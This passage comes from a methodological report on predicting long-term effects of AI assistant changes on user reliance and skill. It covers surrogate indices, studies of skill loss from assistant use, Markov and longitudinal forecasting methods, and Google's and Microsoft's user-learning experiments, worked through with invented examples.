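The surrogate had responded well in every patient in the comparison, so a weak response cannot explain the deaths. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, and the researchers could not say why. The irregular beats may have been partly a sign of heart damage, which would then be an unmeasured common cause of both the beats and the deaths. That would explain why suppressing the beats did not help, but not why more people died, so the drugs almost certainly did harm in some other way. The usual checks on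 a surrogate would not necessarily have given a warning. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* points out that a surrogate can pass them and still produce the paradox.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

There is experimental evidence that AI assistants can improve an early measure while harming something the measure leaves out. In their fraction experiments, Liu and colleagues gave people an assistant and then took it away. They ran three such trials with 1,222 people in the United States, each lasting about 15 minutes. The assistant, GPT-5, already had each practice problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?".

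People were not penalized for mistakes and could skip any problem by pressing a button. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. The third experiment replaced fractions with reading passages like those in American college entrance tests. In that experiment, they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

People with the assistant solved more problems during practice than people without it, but fewer of the three unaided problems that followed. In each cell below, the first figure is for the group that had used the assistant, and the effect size is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

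| Experiment | People recruited | Problems solved unaided | Effect size | Problems skipped | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% vs 73% | −0.42 | 20% vs 11% | 0.25 |
| Fractions, with prior test | 667 | 71% vs 77% | −0.19 | 10% vs 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 201 | 76% vs 89% | −0.42 | 8% vs 1% | 0.42 |

The difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant, although the first experiment probably overstates the loss because of its exclusions.

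In the second experiment, performance seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had an assistant, who solved 77% and skipped 7%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may already have differed in ability or motivation. Those who had the assistant and said they never used it solved 89%, more than any other group. The groups had scored about the same on the prior test, but its three easy questions may have been too few to detect such differences.

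Two features of the design may also have enlarged the gap between the randomised groups. One of the three fraction test problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, which favours people who had worked it out over people who had copied the answer. In the second and third experiments, the instructions urged only people without the assistant to take their time, which could explain some of the difference in persistence.

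Even so, the experiments show how an index built on assisted performance could fail. Suppose a school wants to use practice scores from the first month to predict unaided exam results at the end of the year. Among past pupils, who practised without an assistant, each extra point in practice was associated with an extra half point in the exam. A new assistant raises practice scores by 20 points, so the index predicts a 10-point gain in the exam. But unlike the earlier scores, the new ones partly reflect what the assistant can do. If pupils mostly copy answers, their exam results could fall, and the school couldn't tell from their practice scores.

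The office firm wants to predict reliance, which a loss of skill or patience would probably increase. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and asking for help becomes more attractive each time. That would make a true effect of 5.8 points more plausible. The experiments do not establish the size of the extra effect, because they tested people within minutes and did not track their later use of an assistant.

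### Whether more surrogates would help

The natural response is to measure more things in week four, which is why Athey and colleagues combine surrogates. Earlier criteria for avoiding the surrogate paradox assumed that a treatment worked through a single path, which one surrogate could block. *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates* (Luo, Cai and Geng, 2019) sets out conditions under which several surrogates together can predict the sign of the effect when there are several paths.

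The job-training data offer some support, since a violation of surrogacy was detectable with one quarter of surrogates but not with six. However, collecting the additional surrogates took another 15 months. The firm would be adding more measurements from the same four weeks, which is a weaker remedy.

The choice of which measurements to add also matters. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Among people who saw informative advertisements, those who clicked were more likely to buy. A misleading advertisement can raise clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks would overrate it. Adding other ways of counting clicks would not reduce this error, but adding time spent on the seller's website probably would, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

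Messages sent, days active and minutes spent are the firm's equivalent of clicks. The memory version might raise them all together, and a model with a hundred such measures could still miss both the lost skill and the apologies to clients. De Jong argues that measures of trust or reliance may not show losses of skill, and cites research in which language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their accuracy.

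An unaided test in week four would measure the missing skill directly. Suppose the memory version lowers scores on it by 10 points, and that among past users, each point lower on the test was associated with 0.2 points more reliance in month 12. If the other weights stay the same, including the test raises the estimate by 2 points, to 5.8.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a chess trial that also suggests usage records are not enough. More than 200 students trained for three months with automatic tips, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they wanted. That group improved by 30%, against 64% for the others, and the gap remained weeks after training ended. Early usage records would have looked reassuring because the group asked for help sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four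 turns. They also told interviewers they knew overuse would hurt their learning, so a questionnaire on whether the help was harmful might not have identified who would overuse it.

In the case where the true effect is −1.2 points, the firm could ask users how many of every 100 answers from the assistant they expect to contain a serious mistake. Users who have had to apologise to a client might give a higher number even if they still rate the assistant well overall. If the memory version raises the average response by 10, and each extra expected mistake was associated with half a point less reliance among past users, including this question in the index would lower its estimate by the missing 5 points.

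However, both measures require past data. If the firm starts giving its users unaided tests now, it must wait almost a year to estimate a weight for the score. Past users often could not have answered the most specific questions about a new feature. For example, the firm could ask old-version users about serious mistakes in general, but not about how often the assistant confuses two clients' projects, because the old version remembers neither project.

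Adding surrogates is also a poor way to correct for unmeasured traits. If workload drives both early and late reliance, more measures of early reliance will reflect workload too. The firm would do better to count each person's tasks before the trial and include the count among the starting characteristics. And measurements taken in week four cannot capture the trouble with clients if it begins in week ten.

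## Why an assistant that stays in use breaks the standard calculation

After a training course ends, it can affect people only through what they took from it, so a good set of measurements on the last day might capture its whole effect. But people keep using an assistant. The memory version can still mix up two clients in week ten, and someone who has stopped summarizing projects keeps losing practice all year. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a digital service violates surrogacy by definition, because it keeps affecting users after the trial.

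### The effect of a version that the firm takes away

When a treatment continues, the surrogate index still estimates a real effect, but it is the wrong one for a firm that plans to keep the new version. Tran and colleagues work out which effect it is. Let a user's state be everything about them that matters for later reliance, such as habits, trust and skills. Among people who keep the new version, average reliance in month 12 is

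true average = Σ y · p(y | s₁₂, new) · p(s₁₂ | s₁, new) · p(s₁ | new)

where s₁ is a user's state at the end of a one-month trial, s₁₂ is their state in month 12, y is their reliance in month 12, and the sum runs over all possible values. Reading from the right, the terms give the states people were in when the trial ended, how those states changed over the next 11 months, and how much a person in a given state relies on the version in front of them. The index instead calculates

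index average = Σ y · p(y | s₁₂, old) · p(s₁₂ | s₁, old) · p(s₁ | new)

The last term is the same in both formulas because the trial measured people who had the new version. The other two terms come from past users, who had only the old one. The index therefore treats trial participants as if they went back to the old version on the day the firm measured the surrogates. Better records do not solve this problem, because it occurs even if the surrogates capture each user's state perfectly and past users behave exactly as participants would with the old version.

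The index therefore gives the carryover effect, E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)], but the firm wants the effect of keeping the new version, E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)]. For try-first, a perfect index would give −1 point instead of −12, and the managers would conclude that the change hardly matters.

The error takes another form when an employer compares having an assistant with having none. Suppose the outcome is unaided performance and every past record comes from someone who kept using the assistant. The index then predicts month 12 performance as if both groups had the assistant after the trial, so it estimates the effect of getting the assistant a month earlier.

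Past users may also have received several treatments, such as repeated promotions. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows how to adjust an index by removing the effects of later treatments from the old records, but the adjusted index predicts the outcome "in the absence of any future treatments". The firm needs a prediction that includes the later effects of the new version.

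### One point a month

Suppose the firm tests a version that offers to take over tasks before the user asks. Each month the offers add 1 percentage point to the share of tasks people hand over, while 20% of any existing effect fades. If the effect is e in one month, it is 0.8e + 1 in the next. It starts at 1 point in month 1, reaches 1.8 in month 2, and in month 12 it is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹¹ = 5 × (1 − 0.8¹²) ≈ 4.66 points.

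Past users never had these offers, so their records show the fading but not the monthly additions. In those records, users who were 1 point above similar users in month 1 were on average only 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09, points above them in month 12. The index from a one-month trial is therefore about 0.09 points. The autosurrogate, which is the month-1 effect carried forward unchanged, is 1 point. That is much closer to the true effect than the index is, but still less than a quarter of it.

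A longer trial helps less than one might expect.

| Length of trial | Effect at the end of the trial (autosurrogate) | Index estimate for month 12 | True effect in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 0.09 | 4.66 |
| 3 months | 2.44 | 0.33 | 4.66 |
| 6 months | 3.69 | 0.97 | 4.66 |
| 9 months | 4.33 | 2.22 | 4.66 |

Effects on real platforms can build up much as they do in the example, where the effect grows 2.6-fold between month 2 and the end of the first year. Sigerson and colleagues cite a trial at Pandora, a music streaming service, in which the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double over the same period.

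Real records would probably give an index estimate above 0.09, because they also reflect lasting differences between users, such as workload. If those differences raised the 11-month weight to 0.6, the estimate would be 0.6 points, which is closer to 4.66 only because one error partly cancels another.

Leaving out the later months can also make an estimate too high. If the offers began to annoy people after the first month and reduced the effect by 0.3 points a month, the effect in month 12 would be about −1.3 points. The index and the autosurrogate would both give estimates with the wrong sign.

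### Learning the monthly changes from the trial

The index lacks information about how people change while they have the new version, and the trial itself contains some of it. Tran and colleagues therefore use only trial data, with no historical sample. Their method amounts to four steps:

1. Record each participant's state at the start of a period, their version, their outcome during the period and their state at the end.
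2. For each version, estimate the average outcome in each state and how people move from one state to another.
3. Starting from the participants' initial states, apply these estimates repeatedly, once with the new version throughout and once with the old.
4. Subtract the second result from the first.

In the example, the state is the share of tasks a person hands over. With the old version, next month's share averages 8 + 0.8 × this month's share, so a person at 40% stays there. With the new version, it averages 9 + 0.8 × this month's share, so the same person rises to 41%, then 41.8%, and reaches 44.66% in month 12. One month of data is enough to get the right answer here, because we can see how quickly differences fade by comparing people who started the month at different levels.

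With many measurements, nobody can list every possible state. Tran and colleagues instead estimate a single function, the long-run value of being in state s with version a:

q(s, a) = E[y | s, a] + γ E[q(s′, a) | s, a]

The value is this period's expected outcome plus the expected value of the next state, s′, multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 that gives later periods less weight. Since q appears on both sides, an algorithm can start with a guess and adjust it until the two sides match for the people in the trial. Tran and colleagues also estimate how often long-term users would be in each state compared with trial participants, and use this to correct errors in q. In large samples, the result is right if either estimate is right. Because q combines all future periods, a firm that wants the effect in month 12 alone would have to run the four steps forward to that month.

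The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that a person's next state depends only on their current state and their version of the assistant (the Markov property). The second is that the rules for how people move between states stay the same over time. Reliance may still rise every winter, provided it rises equally in both arms.

Tran and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one, a streaming service made a change that kept people subscribed for longer and raised revenue per subscriber. The change lasted between one and 120 periods. With two periods of data, the method matched the true effect at every duration. The surrogate index estimated the effect of a single period of treatment at every duration. It matched the true effect only when the measurements continued for as long as the treatment did.

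Another test used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Ventilation alone had almost no effect however long it lasted, so the index was accurate for that treatment. The effect of ventilation with antibiotics grew with the length of treatment, and the index was accurate only when treatment lasted a single period.

These simulations are designed to satisfy the Markov property, so they are not evidence that real users' behavior satisfies it. When Tran and colleagues hid a variable that drove the changes in state, their method became severely biased and underestimated the effect.

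### Predicting each week from the weeks before

Huang and colleagues tested a related method on real trials. It uses longitudinal surrogates, which are surrogates measured every week. One set of equations predicts a week's surrogates from those of earlier weeks, and another predicts the outcome. The researchers fit both sets on trial data, separately for each version. To forecast week 7 from two weeks of data, they predict week 3, use that prediction as if it were a measurement to predict week 4, and so on. The estimated effect in week 7 is the difference between the average forecasts for the two versions.

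Under this method, the surrogates in a given week need to capture only the effects of treatment up to that week. The new version can keep having new effects because the equations for its users include them. However, the equations must still hold after the trial ends, or at least change equally in both arms.

Both trials used the search function of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and the outcome was how many days a week people searched. The surrogates were this measure and four others, including the number of searches and the number that led to a click. The first trial gave people shortcuts to small apps they had recently used. It ran for seven weeks with about 1.3 million users, and the effect rose sharply for two weeks before levelling off. From those two weeks of data, the method predicted an effect of 1.347 in week 7, and the true effect was 1.278 (WeChat disguised the data to protect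 users' privacy). Huang and colleagues also applied the standard surrogate index to this trial. Its estimates were far below the true effects, which is consistent with Tran and colleagues' argument.

The second trial lasted 20 weeks and had 3.6 million users, about half of whom saw a list of popular topics in the search box. The effect had no clear trend for seven weeks and then declined, and WeChat decided not to launch the change. The method predicted the decline from eight weeks of data. Huang and colleagues report no forecast from a shorter period, so it is unclear whether four weeks would have been enough.

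They also compared the method with constant extrapolation, which assumes the average effect observed so far will continue and is close to an autosurrogate. In the table, bias is the average error after chance errors cancel out, and mean squared error also includes the chance errors.

| Trial | Weeks of data | Bias, longitudinal surrogates | Bias, constant extrapolation | Squared error, longitudinal surrogates | Squared error, constant extrapolation |
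|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| Shortcuts | 3 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| Shortcuts | 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Popular topics | 8 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
| Popular topics | 9 | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Popular topics | 10 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

Longitudinal surrogates had the smaller bias in all six comparisons but the larger squared error in five. Each forecast feeds into the next, so small errors grow. Huang and colleagues consider the larger squared error acceptable in exchange for less bias, and it may be for a company with millions of users. The office firm has 1,000 people in each arm, so its chance errors would be far larger.

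The errors were also largest among the heaviest users, who matter most in a study of dependence. In the first trial, with two weeks of data, the squared error was about ten times as large for the most active fifth of users as for the least active fifth. The equations are linear, so they cannot represent a threshold after which a habit becomes hard to break. Huang and colleagues tried a more flexible model, but its squared error was eight times that of constant extrapolation, even with more than a million users.

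### Users who learn

Both methods require that once the firm knows a user's version and recorded state, nothing else about the past helps predict what the user does next. This is hard to satisfy. Ben and Carla have similar usage logs, so if the recorded state includes only usage, they get the same forecast. But if both decide in month six to do more of their own work, Ben's reliance will fall and Carla's probably won't. To tell them apart, the firm has to record what each believes about the assistant and what each can do without it.

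A missing variable made the estimates too low in the simulation by Tran and colleagues, but it can also make them too high. Suppose half of any effect fades each month, so the offers' true effect in month 12 is 2 points. Suppose also that the firm does not record workload, and that busy users stay at a high level every month. A comparison between users could then make it look as if only 20% of an effect fades each month, which would raise the forecast to 4.66 points.

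The rules governing change from month to month must also stay the same, which is unlikely while people are still finding out what an assistant can do. Suppose the offers add 1 point a month for four months, until users have discovered every task they want to hand over, and nothing after that. The effect reaches 2.95 points in month 4 and fades to about 0.5 in month 12. A forecast for month 12 based on the first month would still be 4.66 points.

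The rule seems to change in this example because the firm did not record how much each user had left to discover. If the state included that, the same rule could apply all year, adding more for users who had more to discover. A model of how beliefs change could supply such a rule.

Huang and colleagues checked whether their equations were stable by comparing users who had identical surrogates in different weeks. About 7% of the comparisons differed at the 5% significance level, only slightly more than chance would produce. However, some comparisons involved few users, and the check covered only the period that supplied the data, so it could not detect later changes.

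Even if the firm records the right things, its trial may not include anyone in the states that long use produces. Van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* that random assignment ensures that some people have each version, but not that anyone reaches those states. The memory version is an extreme case because it stores more about each user every month. By month 12 it holds a year of projects, and no one in a four-week trial has used an assistant like that.

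When few participants are in the relevant states, estimates become very noisy. Van der Laan and colleagues reduce the noise by restricting the shape of the value function q. If the chosen shape is wrong, their method estimates the closest approximation that the shape allows, which may differ noticeably from the true effect.

### When a record of behaviour might be enough

The firm may not need to measure beliefs and skills directly. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the Markov property becomes more plausible when the state includes earlier measurements or a summary of the user's history. Suppose a user's trust depends on the mistakes they have noticed, and each mistake counts for 20% less every month. If the firm logs every mistake that users notice, six months of records contain about 74% of the total weight and 12 months contain about 93%. A year of records would be a good substitute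 for asking about trust. But if one serious mistake can permanently reduce a user's trust, no fixed length of record is certain to be enough.

A long record also fails when a change doesn't show in behaviour. If one user can no longer summarize a project and another still can, but both let the assistant do it, their logs could look the same for years. A log of completed tasks would reveal the difference if it covered an outage, like the one Ben worked through last spring. If there is no outage, the firm needs to test users without the assistant.

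A short trial limits how much history the firm can use. If the firm predicts a week from the three weeks before it, only the fourth week of a four-week trial has enough history to use. The firm could add records from before the trial, but those show how the user behaved with the old version.

A company that has run many long trials can estimate long-run effects without describing users' states. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 trials at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. They predict a change's effect on day 55 from its effects during the first 20 days, using the past trials whose early effects were most similar. People in the treatment groups continued to be exposed to the changes, so the learned relationship between early and later effects can include the effects of continued use.

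The DoorDash data are also evidence against the standard calculation. If relationships are linear, surrogacy and comparability together imply that treatment effects and ordinary outcomes follow the same trend over time. Hartog and colleagues found that the trends differed (p = 0.000023), although their test cannot identify which assumption failed. To use their method for month 12, the office firm would need a large collection of year-long trials, including some that tested changes users learned about in a similar way, but it has no such trials.

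## How users learn about an assistant, and how a trial can detect it

Without a large collection of year-long trials, the firm has to work out from its own trial how people change as they use a new version. User learning is any change in a person's beliefs, habits or skills that comes from using the assistant and alters how they respond to it. These changes happen at different speeds and sometimes in opposite directions, so four weeks of usage figures can be misleading.

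### Five ways in which users change

| Change in the user | Effect on reliance | What heavier use does |
|---|---|---|
| Learns how often the assistant is right | Rises if the person began too doubtful, falls if too confident | Speeds it up only if the person checks answers |
| Learns to use the assistant well | Usually rises | Speeds it up |
| Loses interest as the novelty fades | Falls | Speeds it up |
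| Forms a habit of using it | Rises | Speeds it up |
| Loses unaided skill | Rises | Speeds it up |

Better technique, habit and lost skill can all be self-reinforcing. Someone who hands over more tasks gets more practice with the assistant and less practice working alone, and both make it more tempting to hand over the next task. A small early difference in reliance between two versions can therefore grow over the year. Better technique sometimes reduces reliance too, for example when someone learns that the assistant is slow at formatting tables and goes back to formatting them by hand.

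Using an assistant teaches people little about its accuracy unless they check its answers. Someone who pastes 50 answers a week into reports without reading them closely learns less than someone who asks five questions and checks every answer. People who already trust the assistant have less reason to check, so heavy users can learn slowly.

Firms that run online trials are familiar with novelty. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe it as a desire to use new technology, which fades over time, and contrast it with primacy, where engagement grows as people adopt the technology. In one of their examples, a trial on Microsoft's msn.com homepage replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the extra clicks on the button dwindled day by day. Sadeghi and colleagues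 think that people clicked because they expected the old button, and stopped once they understood the change. Clicks on the button next to it had also risen by 27%, which fits that explanation. Microsoft ended the trial early. Messages to an assistant could jump early in a trial for a similar reason, if people keep rephrasing requests that used to work.

At Pinterest, a change to badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of platform experts, who mostly agreed that such effects are common but did not agree on how often they would change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

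Ignoring the first days of a trial won't help if something else is changing at the same time. Suppose novelty raises the share of tasks people hand over by 6 percentage points at launch, and this boost halves every week, while habit adds half a point a week. Over the next four weeks, the total effect is 3.5, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.4 points. It looks stable by the end because novelty is fading about as fast as habit is growing. After 12 weeks, the effect is back to 6 points.

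### A model of learning about accuracy

Suppose the firm tests a version that gives the same answers in a more confident tone. Both versions are right 80% of the time, but people given the confident version start out expecting it to be right 90% of the time, while people given the old version expect 70%.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such beliefs. A person with a Beta(18, 2) belief thinks as if they had already seen 18 right answers and two wrong ones, so they expect the next answer to be right with probability 18/20, or 90%. Users of the old version start at Beta(14, 6), which gives 70%. Each right answer that a person checks adds one to the first number, and each wrong answer adds one to the second. After n checks, average trust is

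new version: (18 + 0.8n) / (20 + n)

old version: (14 + 0.8n) / (20 + n)

so the gap between the groups is 4 / (20 + n). If everyone checks five answers a week, the gap is 20 points at the start, 10 points at week 4 and 1.4 points at week 52. Both groups end up close to the true figure of 80%.

Suppose that among past users, each extra point of trust in week 4 was associated with an extra 0.6 of a point in week 52. A surrogate index would then predict a gap of 6 points, more than four times the true one. A weight of 0.6 is plausible because past users differ in lasting ways. The assistant may be better at some people's work than at others', and those people keep trusting it because it keeps being right. A gap caused only by tone has no such lasting cause, so it shrinks. If past users had differed only in their first impressions and their luck with early answers, the weight would have been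 40/280, or about 0.14, and the index would have predicted the correct gap of 1.4 points.

Even that weight gives a wrong prediction if the new version changes how often people check. Suppose the confident tone leads people to check only one answer a week, while users of the old version still check five. The gap is then 13.3 points at week 4 and 3.5 at week 52. With a weight of 0.14, the index predicts only 1.9 points, because the weight reflects how quickly past users learned, and users of the new version learn more slowly. If the tone stopped people checking at all, they would still expect 90% at the end of the year, and the gap would be 10.7 points.

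The treatment can therefore affect how fast users learn about the assistant. The firm's try-first version would probably speed up learning, since people who have written their own attempt can compare it with the assistant's answer. Mistaken beliefs may also have effects that last after the beliefs are corrected. Someone who trusted the assistant too much for six months may have formed a habit or lost a skill, so a trust gap of 1.4 points does not guarantee an equally small gap in reliance.

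### How people respond when an AI is wrong

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compared real people with a model of this kind. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each answered 30 questions, ten each on grammar, travel planning and images. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it and found out whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

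On average, the ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the model predicted (a slope of 0.494). In 67.3% of cases the rating did not move. Among the ratings that did move, the slope was 0.949, close to the full predicted amount. Because the second slope covers only cases in which people reacted, Biswas and colleagues caution against concluding that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention.

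An unchanged rating may also hide a small change in belief. For someone with a Beta(18, 2) belief, a right answer raises trust from 90% to 90.5%, which few people would record on a slider. A wrong answer lowers it to 85.7%. Under the model, people with high trust should therefore react much more to errors than to successes, even if they are unbiased. In the experiment, ratings were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected. They were also slightly more likely to change after an error than after an equally surprising success. This could mean that people take errors more seriously, or just that high ratings have little room to rise.

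Some participants seem not to have learned. Those whose ratings never changed had seen results as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their ratings were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the others.

A forecast depends heavily on whether everyone learns slowly or some people don't learn at all. The table extends the confident-tone example to both cases. In the third row, people give each checked answer half the weight it has in the model. In the fourth, a third of the people in each group never change their minds.

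| How users learn | Trust gap, week 4 | Trust gap, week 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks 5 answers a week | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Users of the new version check only 1 | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| Everyone checks 5, but each counts for half | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Everyone checks 5, but a third never change their minds | 13.3 | 7.6 |

Three of the cases have the same gap at week 4, so the firm cannot tell from average trust which one it is in. An index with a weight of 0.6 would predict 8 points for all three. To distinguish between them, the firm needs to know how many answers people check and how each person's trust changes from week to week.

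The figure of a third is only a rough guide. Biswas and colleagues found that a flat line best described 35.5% of the ten-rating sequences they classified, but their simulations showed that ten ratings are often too few to identify the right description. Someone who doesn't react to the first ten results may still react to later ones. On the other hand, participants were told after every question whether the AI was right. Office workers have to find out for themselves, and some errors are never discovered, so they could well learn more slowly.

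### Google's experiments with search ads

Most firms that directly measure user learning use methods from Google's search ads team. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which the team calls ads blindness. People who see good ones become more willing to click, which it calls sightedness.

Running an ordinary trial for longer did not measure these changes well. Showing more ads immediately affects clicks, and the size of this effect drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the search engine. This drift can easily exceed the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for the drift with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the trial.

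In one design, researchers put both groups on the same version after the trial. Both groups then saw ads chosen in the same way, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from their earlier experience. If both groups go back to the old version, this follow-up measures the carryover effect just after the trial. The researchers also compared the groups under a single version before the trial to check that they started out alike.

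A follow-up gives no results until the trial ends, which can take months, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a comparison that runs during the trial. Each day, they drew a new random sample from a large pool of users who normally had the old version, and gave them the new one for that day only. They compared these users with others who had had the new version since the trial began. Both groups had the new version that day, but only the second had had time to learn about it, so the average difference between them measures the effect of that learning, E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)].

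The two designs can give different answers because some learning is useful only with one version. If people become good at using the memory feature, comparing them with newcomers to the feature will detect that skill, but a comparison made after the firm removes the feature will not. The comparison with newcomers is usually more relevant for a firm that plans to keep the new version. The firm could also give both groups the new version during the follow-up, but it would have to measure the difference before the newcomers caught up.

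Hohnhold and colleagues used the daily comparison to track learning after ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled. A simple curve described the process reasonably well:

learned effect after t weeks = L × (1 − e^(−βt))

Here L is the final size of the learned effect and β is the speed of learning. All ten curves had roughly the same β, so a firm that knows β can estimate L from an early measurement.

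Without a good estimate of how fast users learn, an early measurement is a much weaker guide to the final effect. Suppose the office firm measures a learned effect of 2 points after four weeks. The final effect will be 4 points if half of all learning takes four weeks, but 6.8 points if it takes eight. For changes in social media ranking, Sigerson and colleagues report the equivalent of around a month for half the effect on daily users to appear. Some learning is slower. The effects of mobile ads, for example, were still growing after many weeks.

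In the confident-tone example, where everyone checks five answers a week, the gap closes more slowly over time because each new answer counts for less as experience accumulates. The gap halves in the first four weeks, halves again over the next eight, and halves again over the next 16. A firm that saw the gap halve in four weeks and assumed an exponential curve would predict a gap of 2.5 points at week 12, when the true gap is 5.

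Google then built models that predict learning from short-term measurements. According to Hohnhold and O'Brien, learning depended mainly on how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited.

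Slides from Google (2023), released in a US antitrust case, show how such a change can look at first. A package of changes called Melting Pot sharply reduced the number of ads. Revenue per search fell a lot at first and took several weeks to recover, while total revenue took several months. A two-week trial judged on revenue would have rejected the package. The slides also include a formula that scores an ad as the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance of a click, minus a "blindness" cost.

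This record is encouraging, but the office firm could not simply copy the predictive models. Each data point used to build them came from a long study, so even Google had very few. Hohnhold and colleagues also found interface changes much harder to predict than ad changes, and the try-first version is mostly an interface change. Their curves describe whole populations, so an average that levels off after three months could include people like Carla, whose dependence is still growing.

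Both designs depend on following the same people over time. Google's trials tracked cookies, small files that identify a browser, and people who delete theirs can end up in a different group. Some critics asked whether the apparent learning was an artifact of long-lived cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because larger changes had larger effects and an artifact would be unlikely to vary so consistently with ad quality. An assistant with user accounts avoids most of this problem, but the trial still loses people who stop using it. If the new version drives away users who doubt it, the remaining users will seem to have learned to trust it.

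### Difference-in-differences

Sadeghi and colleagues estimate learning from the two groups of an ordinary trial, with no follow-up and no daily samples. Their estimate is

learning by week t = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

where T is the average outcome in the group with the new version and C is the average in the group with the old one. This is a difference-in-differences estimator. It measures how much the treatment effect has changed since the first week.

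The following invented results come from a 12-week trial of the memory version that ends in the office's busy season.

| Group | Tasks handed over, week 1 | Tasks handed over, week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 30% | 32% |
| Memory version throughout | 33% | 42% |
| Old version until week 12, then memory version | 30% | 37% |

Difference-in-differences gives (42 − 33) − (32 − 30), or 7 points of learning. Comparing long-exposed users with newly exposed ones gives 42 − 37, or 5 points. The estimates differ because the memory version is more useful in the busy season. It adds 5 points for newly exposed users in week 12 but added only 3 in week 1, and difference-in-differences counts the extra 2 points as learning.

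Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but say that seasonal effects large enough to matter are rare in practice. They may be more common in office work, which has deadlines and reporting periods. An update to the underlying model partway through the trial can cause the same error if it helps one version more than the other.

The advantage of difference-in-differences is its precision. In the staggered design that Sadeghi and colleagues describe, the firm divides people into k groups, and another group switches to the new version each period. The variance of the learning estimate is 2kσ²/n, where n is the number of people and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For difference-in-differences it is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a person's outcomes in two periods. Suppose the firm has 2,000 people, a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7.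 With four weekly periods and five groups, the standard error is about 1.8 points for the staggered design and 0.9 for difference-in-differences. With 12 monthly periods and 13 groups, the staggered design's standard error rises to 2.9 points. Google could avoid much of this loss of precision because it had a huge pool of users to draw from each day.

More precision also makes it easier to estimate the speed of learning. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day trial in which an effect faded exponentially at a rate of 0.333 a day. Over 1,000 runs, difference-in-differences gave an average rate of 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. The staggered design gave 0.581, with a standard error of 2.107, which is too imprecise to be of much use. The test was favourable because the effect halved about every two days, so the trial covered almost seven halvings, whereas a four-week trial of an assistant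 may cover only one.

Difference-in-differences also misses anything that people learn in the first period. In the confident-tone example, the trust gap falls from 20 to 16 points during the first week and reaches 10 points by week 4. An estimate that starts at the end of week 1 gives a change of −6 points, although the full change is −10. Shorter periods would reduce this error, but results for a single day are noisier.

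A treatment effect can change over time without any user learning. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a Microsoft application that showed some people a special page the first time they opened it after an update. Views of the regular page fell by 3.1% in the first week, but by the third week the difference was small and no longer statistically significant. The method detected user learning in the first week. But the special page replaced the regular one only once, so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned. Someone who knows the product can spot this easily, but a firm that runs the calculation automatically on hundreds of measures could miss it.

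If the treatment effect is plotted by how many days each person has used the assistant instead of by calendar week, differences between people may look like learning, because those with many days of use are the keenest users. Under any of these methods, the estimate of learning will also be too small if people with the memory version show colleagues on the old version better ways to ask questions, because both groups then improve.

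### When the assistant remembers its user

All three methods attribute differences between groups with different past exposure to changes in the users. But the memory version of the assistant also changes, because after 12 weeks it has stored information about a user's projects that a newcomer's copy lacks. The 5-point difference between the two groups could therefore come mostly from better answers, with very little change in the users.

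The firm could try to separate the effect of changes in users from the effect of what the assistant has stored by clearing the stored projects of some randomly chosen long-term users at the start of week 12. Suppose those users hand over 38% of their tasks that week, compared with 37% for newcomers and 42% for long-term users with their projects intact. Then 1 point of the 5-point difference between newcomers and long-term users with intact projects comes from changes in the users, and 4 points come from what the assistant has stored.

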